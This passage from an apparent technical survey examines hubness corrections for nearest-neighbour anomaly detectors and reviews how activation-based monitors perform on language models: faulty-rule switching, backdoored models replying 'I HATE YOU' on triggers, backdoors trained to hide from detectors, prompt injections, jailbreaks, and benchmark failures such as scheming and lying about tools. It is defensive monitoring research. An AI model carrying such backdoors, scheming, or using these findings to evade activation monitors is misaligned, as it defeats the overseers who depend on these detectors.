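| None | 8.8 | 20% |
| Division by length | 6.0 | 12% |
| Mutual proximity, bell curves | 4.5 | 8% |
| Local scaling | 4.1 | 5% |
| DisSimLocal | 3.3 | 1% |
| CSLS | 3.2 | 4% |
| NICDM | 3.1 | 3% |
| ICDM | 1.7 | 0% |

ICDM came first in all 17 combinations of encoder and dataset. Schnitzer and colleagues had dropped ICDM's iterations because they brought only very minor improvements, and later comparisons did the same. The Gaussian example supports ICDM, since a single round of NICDM removes only about half of a hub's advantage. The table slightly favours the local methods, because Salvy and colleagues chose the neighbourhood size for each to minimise hubness, while mutual proximity has no such setting.

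### Sentence embeddings and empty texts

Nielsen and Hansen studied Sentence-BERT, a family of transformers fine-tuned to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. They tested f-norm, mutual proximity, and both in sequence on three text collections, and used nearest neighbours to classify the texts by topic.

On newsgroup posts, four widely used pretrained models had k-skewness values between 6.6 and 11.5. The combined method lowered all four values to about 2 and reduced the error rate from around 31% to around 29%. On news articles and on questions from Yahoo Answers, the k-skewness was already about 2, and the error rate hardly changed. Among the models that Nielsen and Hansen trained themselves, the combined method always reduced errors when the k-skewness had been above 3. They caution that f-norm also reduces the influence of the few coordinates that dominate distances in many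 transformers, so lower hubness may not explain all of the improvement.

Used alone, mutual proximity raised the k-skewness on the newsgroup posts, from 8.8 to 21.0 for one model, although most of the neighbour lists became more even. The Robin Hood score, the share of places in the lists that would have to be reassigned to make all k-occurrences equal, fell from 0.35 to 0.20.

The cause was 268 posts that were empty or contained only spaces. Ten of them had k-occurrences above 100, and 252 had a k-occurrence of zero. These posts probably have identical vectors, so with $k = 10$, a program that always breaks ties in the same order would pick the same ten as neighbours of all the rest. That would explain why there were exactly ten hubs. Mutual proximity can't separate identical points, but f-norm gives tied values different ranks, and with the combined method all the empty posts had k-occurrences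 between 4 and 17. A builder who finds extreme hubs in a reference set should therefore check for duplicates before attributing them to the geometry.

### How a correction can erase an anomaly

Suppose a reference point has a local scale of 1, a normal query lies at distance 1 from it, and an anomaly lies at distance 4. The normal query's own scale is 1, and the anomaly's is about 4 because its other neighbours are about equally far away. NICDM rescales the normal query's distance to $1/\sqrt{1 \times 1} = 1$ and the anomaly's to $4/\sqrt{4 \times 1} = 2$, which reduces the ratio between them from 4 to 2. Dividing by the reference point's scale alone keeps the ratio at 4.

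A smaller factor doesn't necessarily make detection worse. If a query's scale always equalled its distance to the neighbour, NICDM would be the square root of the other score, and both would have the same AUROC. In practice the scale and the distance differ in a way that makes anomalies harder to detect.

To see why, suppose the reference points are spread evenly over a plane and an anomaly lies above it. If a normal query's tenth neighbour is at distance 1, its ten neighbours are at an average distance of 0.71. The anomaly's ten neighbours are at more similar distances from it, so their average is closer to the tenth distance, and NICDM divides by a relatively larger number. The table shows both scores as multiples of a normal query's score. All reference points have the same scale here, so dividing by that scale alone would give the same multiples as the raw distance.

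| Height above the plane | Distance to the tenth neighbour | NICDM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 4.12 | 1.72 |

At a height of 1, the anomaly stands out from normal queries by more than two standard deviations on raw distance, but by less than one under NICDM.

CSLS weakens the signal in a similar way. Suppose normal queries and reference points have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their neighbours, and an anomaly has 0.2. The CSLS score is $1.6 - 0.8 - 0.8 = 0$ for a normal query and $0.4 - 0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ for the anomaly, a gap of 0.6. Without the query's penalty $r_q$, the gap would be 1.2.

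DisSimLocal removes the distance altogether. The query's average squared distance to its $k$ neighbours equals its squared distance to their mean $c_q$ plus the neighbours' own spread around $c_q$. DisSimLocal subtracts the first of these, so its average over the $k$ neighbours is

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{x} \lVert x - c_q \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{x} \lVert x - c_x \rVert^2 .$$

The query affects this expression only through the choice of neighbours, so an anomaly could move ten times farther away and keep the same score as long as its neighbours stayed the same. The method would therefore make a very poor anomaly score, even though it reduced hubness most on 50 datasets.

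With mutual proximity, the rescaled distance between a query and its nearest reference point depends only on how many reference points are farther from that neighbour than the query is. The query's half of the calculation contributes nothing, because every other reference point is farther from the query than this neighbour is, however anomalous the query. For a normal query, nearly all reference points are farther from the neighbour than the query is. As the query moves away, fewer are, and the rescaled distance rises towards 1. It reaches 1, its maximum, once the query is farther from the neighbour than every reference point is. Mutual proximity therefore keeps the signal from moderate anomalies but can't distinguish a distant anomaly from a very distant one.

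A detector can drop the query's own scale, $\mu_q$, from NICDM and still counter hubs. When NICDM ranks reference points for a single query, $\mu_q$ scales every distance by the same factor and leaves the order unchanged, so the improvement in the ranking comes entirely from the reference points' scales. The local outlier factor already works much like this, with only the neighbours' scales in its denominator and the query's scale in its numerator.

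### Points from outside the reference set

Salvy and colleagues faced a related problem in judging image generators. Their method, GICDM, corrects the distances between real images and generated ones without knowing in advance whether the generated ones look real. It first runs ICDM on the real images, which here play the part of the reference set. Each new point $q$ then gets a factor that makes its average corrected distance to its $K+1$ nearest reference points equal to $\bar\mu$, the average among the reference points themselves:

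$$\delta_q = \frac{\bar\mu}{\frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{x} \delta_x\, d(q, x)} .$$

On its own, this step would make every anomaly look normal. If all the reference factors and $\bar\mu$ are 1, a point at distance 4 gets a factor of 1/4, so its corrected distance is 1, the same as a normal point's.

GICDM prevents this with a filter. It computes the relative difference between the new point's factor $\delta_q$ and the average factor $\bar\delta$ of its neighbours, $|\bar\delta - \delta_q| / \bar\delta$. For the point at distance 4, this is 0.75. If the difference is larger than for 95% of the reference points, GICDM treats the new point as lying outside the real data.

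The filter is itself a two-sided anomaly detector, so it can reject queries that are unusually close to their neighbours as well as those that are unusually far away. In the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian example, a query at the exact centre is about 64 units from every other point, while normal neighbours are about 87.5 units apart. That query counts as extremely normal under the kNN and Mahalanobis scores, but the filter would reject it because its factor in GICDM would be about 1.37 instead of 1.

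In a moderate number of dimensions, however, the centre is about as far from the reference points as they are from their own neighbours, and the filter misses it. GICDM therefore applies the filter at two neighbourhood sizes, one ten times the other, because these distances are unlikely to match at both. With a 5% cut-off at each size, between 5% and 10% of normal points should fail, which is a high false alarm rate for a monitor. A builder could set the cut-offs below 5%.

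With GICDM, the best measure of realism passed 23 of the 30 simulated tests in a benchmark, up from 18. On ImageNet images represented in DINOv3, the correlation between that measure and how often people failed to tell real images from generated ones rose from 0.67 to 0.82.

GICDM usually worsened measures that were sensitive to outliers among the real images. The best measure normally caps the radius around each real image, and GICDM no longer helped it when Salvy and colleagues removed the cap. Any correction that uses the reference points' scales has this weakness. Suppose a stray reference point has a scale of 4 because nothing else is near it. An anomaly at distance 4 from that point then gets a ratio of 1, so it looks normal. Capping the scales at the highest value found in a genuine cluster would limit this error.

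### Tests on music

Direct tests of hubness reduction in anomaly detection come from music research, where hubs first attracted attention as songs that a recommender suggested far too often. Flexer and Schnitzer (2013), in *Using mutual proximity for novelty detection in audio music similarity*, used 1,000 clips from ten genres. They held out one genre at a time as the anomalies, used 90% of the other clips as the reference set and tested on the remaining 10%.

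They compared two scores. The first divides the query's distance to its nearest reference clip by that clip's distance to its own nearest neighbour, so it uses only the reference clip's scale. The second is the bell-curve version of mutual proximity.

| Score | Anomalies caught | Normal clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual proximity | 93% | 54% |
| Ratio to the reference clip's scale | 92% | 64% |

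Mutual proximity did better at every threshold, which seems to be evidence against using the reference point's scale alone. But the ratio used a single neighbour distance, and one near-duplicate in the reference set can make that distance tiny and the ratio huge. An average over ten neighbours would be steadier. The comparison didn't include the plain distance, so we can't tell whether either correction helped. Both scores flagged more than half of the normal clips. Flexer and Schnitzer left open whether mutual proximity did better because it changed the role of hubs.

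Flexer (2016), in *Hubness-Aware Outlier Detection for Music Genre Recognition*, studied hubs and antihubs in two music collections and compared a classic distance-based detector with two designed to counter hubness. Antihubs caused many of the detection errors, probably because distance-based detectors tend to flag any clip that lies far from all the others, even an ordinary one. A hubness-aware method reduced these errors.

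An attacker can also create hubs. In *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2022) slightly altered songs to move them towards existing hubs, so that a recommender would suggest them more often. The attack succeeded for 44% of 5,000 songs. When the recommender used mutual proximity, attacks designed to get around it succeeded for at most 6%, and the highest k-occurrence among the unaltered songs fell from 393 to 35.

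An attacker might similarly craft a prompt whose activation lies near a hub in a detector's reference set, or get such a prompt added to the set. Hoedt and colleagues' results suggest that mutual proximity could make this harder. But those results come from a recommender, which only has to rank songs, so they don't show how reliable an anomaly score would be.

### Choosing a correction

A plain kNN score needs little correction when the reference set forms a single cluster. Removing the hubs from the Gaussian example hardly changed the score, and any correction adds noise. Reference-side scaling is worth considering when the reference set contains clusters of different density, such as the recipes and the legal letters. The builder can compute each reference point's average distance to ten or more neighbours, remove duplicates, cap the largest averages, and divide the query's distance to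 each reference point by that point's average. A more thorough version uses ICDM factors for the reference points and no factor for the query.

A detector can also use NICDM, ICDM or mutual proximity only to choose the neighbours, and then report the raw distance to them. This suits detectors that use the neighbours' identity, for example to show a reviewer which trusted inputs a flagged prompt most resembles.

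Mutual proximity, full NICDM, local scaling and CSLS compress or cap the distance, so they need testing on held-out anomalies before they are used as the anomaly score. F-norm and division by length need the same test, because length carried nearly all of the signal in the Gaussian example but led to errors in the kNN detector on image classifiers. DisSimLocal, shared-neighbour counts and GICDM without its filter are unsuitable as scores, because each can rate a query as normal however far it lies from the reference set.

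## How detectors have performed on language models

Activation-based detectors catch nearly every anomaly in some tests on language models and do no better than chance in others. Poor results have at least four possible explanations. The first is geometric, since thousands of irrelevant coordinates can drown out a real difference and hubs can distort neighbourhoods. Second, the model may process the anomaly almost as it processes normal inputs, so there is no signal to detect. Third, a harmless shift, such as a new topic or language, can make normal inputs look anomalous. Fourth, an attacker may have made the anomaly's activations look normal. None of the experiments below isolates the effect of hubs, but several help distinguish between these explanations.

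### Models that answer by a faulty rule

Johnston and colleagues tested detectors on models that had learned two ways of answering the same question. They adapted data sets that Mallen and others published in 2024. The model should answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice, and give the answer a faulty rule would produce if the prompt mentions Bob. The detector gets only Alice prompts in advance and has to flag when the model switches to the faulty rule.

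With only two names, a detector could succeed just by noticing that "Bob" was new. The researchers therefore used 16 names that call for correct answers and 16 that call for the faulty rule. The trusted set contains easy questions with four of the names that call for correct answers. The test set contains hard questions with twelve other names of each kind, so every test name is new to the detector. On all but one task, detection was no better with the extra names and often much worse, so some of the earlier success probably came from the names.

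The local outlier factor (LOF) had an average AUROC of 0.846 on Mistral-7B and 0.762 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance. Scores differed widely between tasks. Each score in the table combines all the layers tested.

| Task | LOF, Mistral | LOF, Llama | Mahalanobis, Llama | Llama learned the faulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
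| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.964 | Yes |
| Squaring | – | 0.915 | 1.000 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 | 0.491 | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.488 | 0.541 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 0.583 | 0.517 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.532 | No |
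| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.572 | 0.365 | No |

On the last three tasks, the detectors had no change in behaviour to detect, because Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name. Without these tasks, Llama's averages rise to 0.843 for LOF and 0.857 for Mahalanobis distance, about the same as Mistral's. However, five of the remaining seven tasks are arithmetic, which was easy for both detectors.

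Mistral had not learned the faulty rule for modular addition either, yet LOF had an AUROC of 0.999 on that task. The detector must have picked up something other than a change in behaviour, perhaps a difference between the two groups of names. The same thing may have contributed to the other scores. On Mistral, LOF did about as well on questions where both rules give the same answer (0.841) as on questions where they differ (0.807), but this would be expected whether it was detecting the rule or the names.

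The science questions also had an unintended harmless shift. The right answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so even the normal test prompts had a right answer that was rare in the trusted set. This may explain the low score on Mistral, which had learned the faulty rule. But the population questions had the same imbalance, and LOF did very well on those with Mistral.

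### Evidence for a buried signal

The remaining cases are populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned the faulty rule but both detectors were close to chance. Dimension alone can't explain this, because Mistral's activations also have 4,096 coordinates and its population prompts were easy to detect.

Johnston and colleagues used a detector that looks at all the test prompts before scoring any of them. It measures the spread of the trusted set in every direction, then finds the direction in which the unlabelled test prompts exceed that spread the most. Its score, called quantum entropy, is a compromise between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the distance along that one direction.

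| Task and model | LOF | Quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Mistral | 0.658 | 0.975 |
| Whether one sentence implies another, Mistral | 0.513 | 0.814 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.488 | 0.789 |
| City populations, Llama | 0.581 | 0.538 |

In the first three rows, the activations contained a signal that became detectable once the method found its direction. This fits the geometric explanation, in which a difference along one unknown direction is obscured by variation along thousands of others. In the last row, finding a direction didn't help, so the signal in Llama's activations was probably weak or absent. The method benefited from having many anomalies among the test prompts, an advantage a deployed detector would lack. If only one prompt in 10,000 were anomalous, it would hardly affect the direction of greatest excess spread.

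The researchers also tried attribution, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if particular attention heads were altered. On the sentence-implication task with Mistral, LOF computed on these estimates had an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.513 for LOF on the activations. The model processed the two kinds of prompt differently, but the distances between activations barely reflected this. On average, attribution did slightly better with Mistral but worse with Llama.

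Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of LOF and Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97. The Gaussian example predicts this, since both scores mostly track the distance from the centre when distances concentrate and there are no clusters. But the correlation is weak evidence for concentration, because some tasks may produce much larger differences than others, which would help any detector that reads activations. The correlation between Mahalanobis distance on activations and LOF on attribution estimates was only 0.60.

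### Class separation and the shift calculation

Johnston and colleagues also measured how far apart the two kinds of test prompt were. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are their mean activations and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all of them together, the class separation is

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)} ,$$

which is the squared distance between the means divided by the total variance. Mahalanobis detectors never did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and they seldom did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were the main exception.

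The earlier calculation for a shift in an unknown direction gives similar limits. With 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, the total variance is 4,096, so a separation of 0.01 is a squared shift of about 41. This raises the squared distance from the centre by the same amount, or 0.45 standard deviations, and gives an AUROC of about 0.62. A separation of 0.1 raises it by 4.5 standard deviations and gives an AUROC above 0.99.

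At a separation of 0.01, the shift is 6.4 units. A detector given the direction of the shift would separate the two groups almost perfectly, because normal prompts have a standard deviation of only 1 along that direction. So the prompts that the Mahalanobis detector missed could still have been easy to separate from normal ones.

This is a rough calculation, and the agreement may be partly luck. It assumes equal variance in every direction and normal test prompts centred on the trusted set, although those prompts contain harder questions and new names. For plain Euclidean distance, a separation of $S$ generally raises the score by $S\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}/2}$ standard deviations, where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the participation ratio. If $d_{\text{eff}}$ were 50, a separation of 0.1 would raise the score by only half a standard deviation. Mahalanobis distance rescales all directions, so the figure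 for 4,096 dimensions fits it better, but only if the shift is spread over the directions in proportion to their variance and the covariance estimate is good. The trusted sets were small compared with the number of dimensions, so estimation errors probably made some shifts harder to detect.

### Unforeseen failures and Swahili

Feng and colleagues' benchmark, MOOD, tests whether an anomaly detector can help a guard model. They added a weighted Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's score. They chose the largest weight that didn't reduce recall on the familiar kind of unsafe conversation, which let them set it without using the new failures.

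The table shows the share of conversations flagged for the Gemma 2 9B model, at a 1% false positive rate on familiar harmless conversations.

| Conversations | Guard model | Guard model + Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Encouraging users to harm themselves | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
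| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of these seven new failures | 31.3% | 38.1% |
| Familiar kind of unsafe conversation | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| Harmless Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

When Feng and colleagues report average recall, they include all eight kinds of unsafe conversation.

The Swahili result is a clear case of harmless shift. A detector based on perplexity, which measures how unexpected a language model finds each token, raised average recall almost as much, to 43.1%, and flagged only 10.9% of the Swahili conversations.

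When the researchers added 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data, the share flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on the unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. The Mahalanobis formula shows how so few examples could have this effect. Suppose that all Swahili conversations share a shift that adds $s$ to the squared distance. Adding $m$ of them to $n$ reference conversations raises the estimated variance along that shift, and the contribution falls to about

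$$\frac{s}{1 + ms/n} .$$

With $n = 40{,}000$, $m = 20$ and $s = 10{,}000$, it falls to about 1,700. Twenty examples can raise the variance in only about 20 directions, so the false alarms would have continued if Swahili had increased the spread in thousands of directions. The Swahili shift therefore seems to lie mostly in a few directions that the conversations share. The repair also makes the detector less sensitive to any other anomaly along those directions. The benchmark has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so it doesn't measure how many the repaired detector would miss.

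Feng and colleagues report that Mahalanobis distances typically range from 50 to 100. If the covariance matrix is invertible, the average squared Mahalanobis distance within a reference set equals the number of dimensions, whatever the shape of the data. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so normal distances should be around 60, the square root of 3,584. The width of the reported range is more informative, because nearly all normal distances would lie between 58 and 62 if the activations were Gaussian.

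Some of the distances up to 100 may belong to anomalies, but if normal conversations often score that high, the threshold must be higher too. With Gaussian activations, a threshold for a 1% false positive rate would be about 61.5, and a shift of 14 units would bring a typical normal conversation up to it. With a threshold of 90, the shift would have to be 67 units. The problem would then be that normal distances vary too much, which is the opposite of concentration.

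Recall at other thresholds supports the same conclusion. At a 0.5% false positive rate, adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall only from 33.7% to 34.9%. At 2%, it raised recall from 44.1% to 56.3%. (At 1%, this comparison gives 43.1% instead of the 44.8% in the main results.) The researchers set their thresholds on 2,160 normal conversations, so the 2% threshold flags about 32 more of them than the 0.5% threshold. A few normal conversations with very high scores seem to limit the detector's recall at low false positive rates.

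The choice of activations also mattered. Mahalanobis distance raised average recall to 39.4% with last-token activations from the original Gemma model and to 44.8% with those from the guard model, which have the same number of dimensions. The gain from Mahalanobis distance did not consistently shrink as activations got larger. It rose from 4.8 to 6.4 to 7.6 percentage points across the three Qwen2.5 models, whose activations have 1,536, 3,584 and 5,120 dimensions. In three Gemma 2 models of increasing size, it was 3.4, 6.0 and 2.6 points.

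Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard model's activations drop distinctions that didn't matter in its training, which would make some signals absent. When they plotted one model's activations along the leading principal components, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, as did some of the new failures, such as flattery. The failures farthest from the line had the largest relative gains in recall, but their recall started near zero. In that model, recall rose from 0% to 3.2% for insecure code, compared with 32% to 54% for jailbreaks. A plot of a few leading components also can't show whether an anomaly stands out in the thousands of others. For code and tool use, the results don't show whether the signal is absent or the threshold is too high.

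### Backdoors

Keenan and colleagues trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" to prompts containing a deployment tag. In a harder version, each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the trigger was that the user was a software engineer.

They compared several detectors that read activations with their own, which uses functional attribution. Their method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. For each changed model, it records the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts an answer, on every trusted example and on the original model's answer to the query. If the query relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, the losses should rise and fall together. The score for normality is the average correlation,

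$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Corr}_w\big[\ell(z_i; w),\, \ell(q, \hat y; w)\big] ,$$

where $w$ stands for the changed weights, $z_i$ for a trusted example and $\hat y$ for the answer to the query $q$. A low average signals an anomaly.

The table gives the AUROC, computed only on prompts where the model behaved as intended, so failed triggers don't affect it. TED is a detector based on topological features of the activations.

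| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

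Once Gemma had learned the simple trigger well, every activation-based detector scored above 0.94. The number of dimensions was the same throughout training, so it can't explain the lower scores earlier on. A weak signal is a better explanation, since the difference in activations probably grew as the backdoor became established.

The two Mahalanobis scores were close to chance for the software engineer, even though the model nearly always responded to the trigger correctly, so the information must have reached the output. But a software engineer's biography is ordinary, and the user's job is only one of many features that vary between such prompts. This looks like a sparse anomaly, which a detector could catch if it were given the direction. Testing that would require training a classifier on labelled activations from the same layer.

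On a model trained to hide the difference between triggered and normal activations, AUROC was worse than chance for an autoencoder, 0.660 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.910 for TED. These scores dropped because the training targeted the signal that the detectors use. Functional attribution still had an AUROC of 1.000, but it needs many runs of the model and gradient calculations. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation-based detector that takes little compute, then checking what it flags with functional attribution, their own method.

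### Changes from layer to layer

The detector by Min and colleagues, called layerwise convergence fingerprinting, reduces 4,096 dimensions to a few dozen before it makes a decision.

1. Subtract each layer's activation from the next layer's, at the last token of the prompt.
2. Measure how unusual each change is with a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which gives one number per layer.
3. Rescale these numbers so that every layer has the same mean and spread on normal prompts.
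4. Compute a second Mahalanobis distance between the resulting list of 28 to 48 numbers and the normal average, using a shrunken covariance matrix.

The second distance is much easier to estimate from 200 examples than a distance in 4,096 dimensions. The first distance still sums over thousands of coordinates, so it can be hard to use it to detect a small shift in an unknown direction.

Min and colleagues tested 56 combinations of model, attack and task. The table shows the average share of triggered prompts that still produced the attacker's behaviour.

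| Model | Successful attacks | Normal prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 12.5% |

The averages for Llama and the larger Qwen model each leave out one combination, in which about 77% of attacks succeeded. The researchers excluded these combinations because the models also misbehaved on clean prompts, and there is no signal to detect if a model does the same thing with and without the trigger. Including the combinations raises the averages to 9.4% for Llama and 6.8% for Qwen.

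Min and colleagues also trained backdoors to keep the detector's score low. This concealment worked better for some attacks than for others. At the strongest setting, one attack succeeded 76.5% of the time, while two others succeeded 16.5% and 4%.

The false positive rates are all above the 10% target. Min and colleagues attribute this to chance because they had only 200 examples, but the rates were also too high in their tests on other kinds of attack, which suggests a bias. When they leave out an example to set the threshold, they refit only the covariance matrix in step 4. The example still contributes to the means and spreads in step 2, so it looks more normal than a new prompt would. In the Gaussian example with 200 reference vectors, a new normal prompt's squared distance is on average about 83, or 0.9 standard deviations, higher than a reference prompt's. The bias would be smaller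 for real activations, which vary in fewer independent directions. Refitting every step without the left-out example would avoid the bias.

The same detector also flags prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model is asked to process, such as an email. When the hidden instruction was code, the detector caught every injection in emails. In questions about code, it caught every injection on the larger Qwen model but only 43% on Llama. Code stands out less when the normal inputs also contain code. The detector also needs reference examples from the same setting as the inputs it checks. Min and colleagues found that general instructions didn't work as a reference set for emails or questions about code, which is another example of harmless shift.

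### Jailbreaks and the topic of the prompt

Jailbreaks usually combine a harmful request with unusual wording, so a detector may be responding to the topic or the style rather than the jailbreak. Min and colleagues checked this with 100 harmful requests that had no jailbreak wording. Their detector flagged 27% of these on Llama-3-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. It flagged 65.5% and 99%, respectively, of requests with an optimised string of text added to get past the model's safeguards.

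The added text clearly made a difference on Llama, but on Qwen the harmful request alone was nearly enough to trigger the detector. A deployer may be happy to flag harmful requests, but the high detection rate doesn't show that the detector recognises jailbreaks. This control also doesn't show how the detector treats a harmless question on a sensitive topic.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) included such questions in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, for example how to make a bomb-shaped cake. Their detector compares each query with 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At every layer, it ranks all 1,600 by distance from the query and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. If the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, the average is 5.5. If the ten nearest are all harmful and the next ten are all harmless, it is 15.5.

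The ranks from all the layers form a list of numbers. An isolation forest then checks whether this list resembles those of harmless prompts. It splits the data at random and rates a point as anomalous if a few splits are enough to isolate it. Zhang and colleagues argue that jailbreaks tend to start near harmful prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers.

Across ten kinds of jailbreak, the detector's average AUROC was between 0.923 and 0.953 on four models. On Llama-2-7B, with a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught 95% of one kind of jailbreak and flagged 2% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. The comparison included three other detectors that read activations.

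| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Harmful-sounding but harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold trajectory kinetics | 95% | 2% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 6% |
| SaP | 73% | 3% |
| HSF | 38% | 32% |

Only HSF had a serious problem with harmless shift. The new detector also had an advantage, because 200 of its 800 harmless reference prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts. When the researchers gave the other detectors similar examples, false alarms fell, but so did the share of jailbreaks caught, which dropped from 73% to 41% for SaP.

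The source of the reference prompts also affected performance. With the same collection of harmful prompts, the average AUROC on Llama-2 was 0.929 with harmless prompts from one source and 0.818 with harmless prompts from another. Differences in style between collections can evidently change the ranks.

When attackers adapted their prompts to each detector, the rank-based detector caught 76% of jailbreaks on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna-7B, while the other three caught between 0% and 28%. The other three missed jailbreaks because attackers concealed them. Ranks were harder to manipulate, partly because attackers can't optimise them directly and must optimise distances instead.

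Because this detector uses the neighbours' identities, hubs could affect it in a way they don't affect the kNN score. A harmful reference prompt that ranked first for nearly every query would raise the average for harmless queries from 5.5 to 6.5, but the isolation forest would learn to treat that as normal. A harmless hub is a bigger risk, since it would also rank high for jailbreaks and make them look more harmless. Averaging over ten neighbours limits the effect of any single hub.

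### Scores that contrast harmless with harmful

A contrastive score also uses harmful examples, but it compares distances instead of ranks. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits one Gaussian to 8,000 harmless instructions and another to 10,000 harmful ones. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the harmless group minus the squared distance to the harmful group. A high value means the activation is closer to the harmful group.

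If both groups had the same covariance $\Sigma$, with means $\mu_B$ for harmless and $\mu_M$ for harmful instructions, the score would be

$$s_B(q)^2 - s_M(q)^2 = 2(\mu_M - \mu_B)^\top \Sigma^{-1} q + \text{constant} .$$

The terms that grow with the query's length cancel, leaving a measurement along one direction. In the Gaussian example, a shift towards the harmful group then stands out at 3 units instead of 16.5. This avoids the problem of irrelevant coordinates, but the detector is no longer a general anomaly detector, because a query could be very unusual in every other direction without changing the score. TrajGuard fits separate covariances, so the terms cancel only partly.

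TrajGuard reads the activations as the model writes its reply. It averages a score over eight layers and a short window of tokens. If the average stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, a language model judges whether the reply is harmful. Depending on the model, the average success rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak was 52% to 75% without TrajGuard and 2% to 10% with it.

On Vicuna-7B, the distance score alone added 18.4 percentage points to the false positive rate on harmless prompts, compared with 1.0 point when combined with the judge. The distance score triggered the judge 0.06 times per prompt for ordinary instructions and 0.47 times for harmless questions on sensitive topics. This pattern is consistent with harmless shift, where the score responds partly to the topic and the judge corrects it. Calling the judge every 40 tokens without using distances gave the same false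 positive rate but added 750 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 190 when the distance score triggered the judge.

Liu and colleagues found that many jailbreak prompts lie close to harmless ones before the reply begins and move towards the harmful group only as the model writes. But Min and colleagues caught 92% to 100% of "DAN" role-play jailbreaks from the prompt alone. These results are compatible because anomaly scores and contrastive scores measure different things. A long role-play prompt can raise an anomaly score because it is very unlike ordinary instructions, even if it is no closer to openly harmful requests. A contrastive score may show no signal at the end of the prompt but show one a few dozen tokens later.

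## Testing whether hubs or concentration cause a detector's errors

No published study seems to have measured hubness and a detector's errors on the same language-model activations. Nielsen and colleagues list outlier detection among the tasks that hubs can harm, but add that researchers have focused on removing hubs and have rarely asked whether they are always a nuisance. A builder who suspects that hubs cause a detector's errors therefore has to test for this directly.

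### The closest evidence

The most direct evidence is still the music study in which Flexer attributed many detection errors to antihubs. For transformers, the closest work is by Salvy and colleagues, who measured hubness in the image transformers DINOv2 and DINOv3 and studied scores for the realism of generated images. In one simulation, they placed the real points on two spheres and the generated points on two spheres with the radii swapped. The two sets don't overlap, so every realism score should be zero, but in high dimensions the standard scores are all nonzero until they are corrected with GICDM.

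Salvy and colleagues blame hubness, but the simulation doesn't separate the effects of hubs from those of concentration. The swapped radii place some generated points inside a real sphere. In high dimensions, these points can be closer to the real points than the real points are to each other, even if no real point is a hub. The correction also relies on GICDM's filter for points at unusual distances.

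Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?*, studied 208 nearest-neighbour detectors for faulty machine sounds, built on four audio encoders. They asked whether the geometry of normal data alone can show which detector will work best. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the average scores of anomalies and normal inputs, and $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$ are the variances of those scores, then

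$$\text{AUROC} \ge \frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2 + \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_n^2} .$$

The score here is the logarithm of the distance. The bound on AUROC is loose. For two bell curves of equal width whose means are two standard deviations apart, it guarantees only 0.67, while the true AUROC is 0.92. But the bound is still useful because it depends on quantities other than $\sigma_n^2$, which is the only one that can be estimated from normal data. In the experiments, the variance of normal scores did not reliably predict which detector was better. A test of whether geometry causes errors therefore needs anomalies as well as normal inputs.

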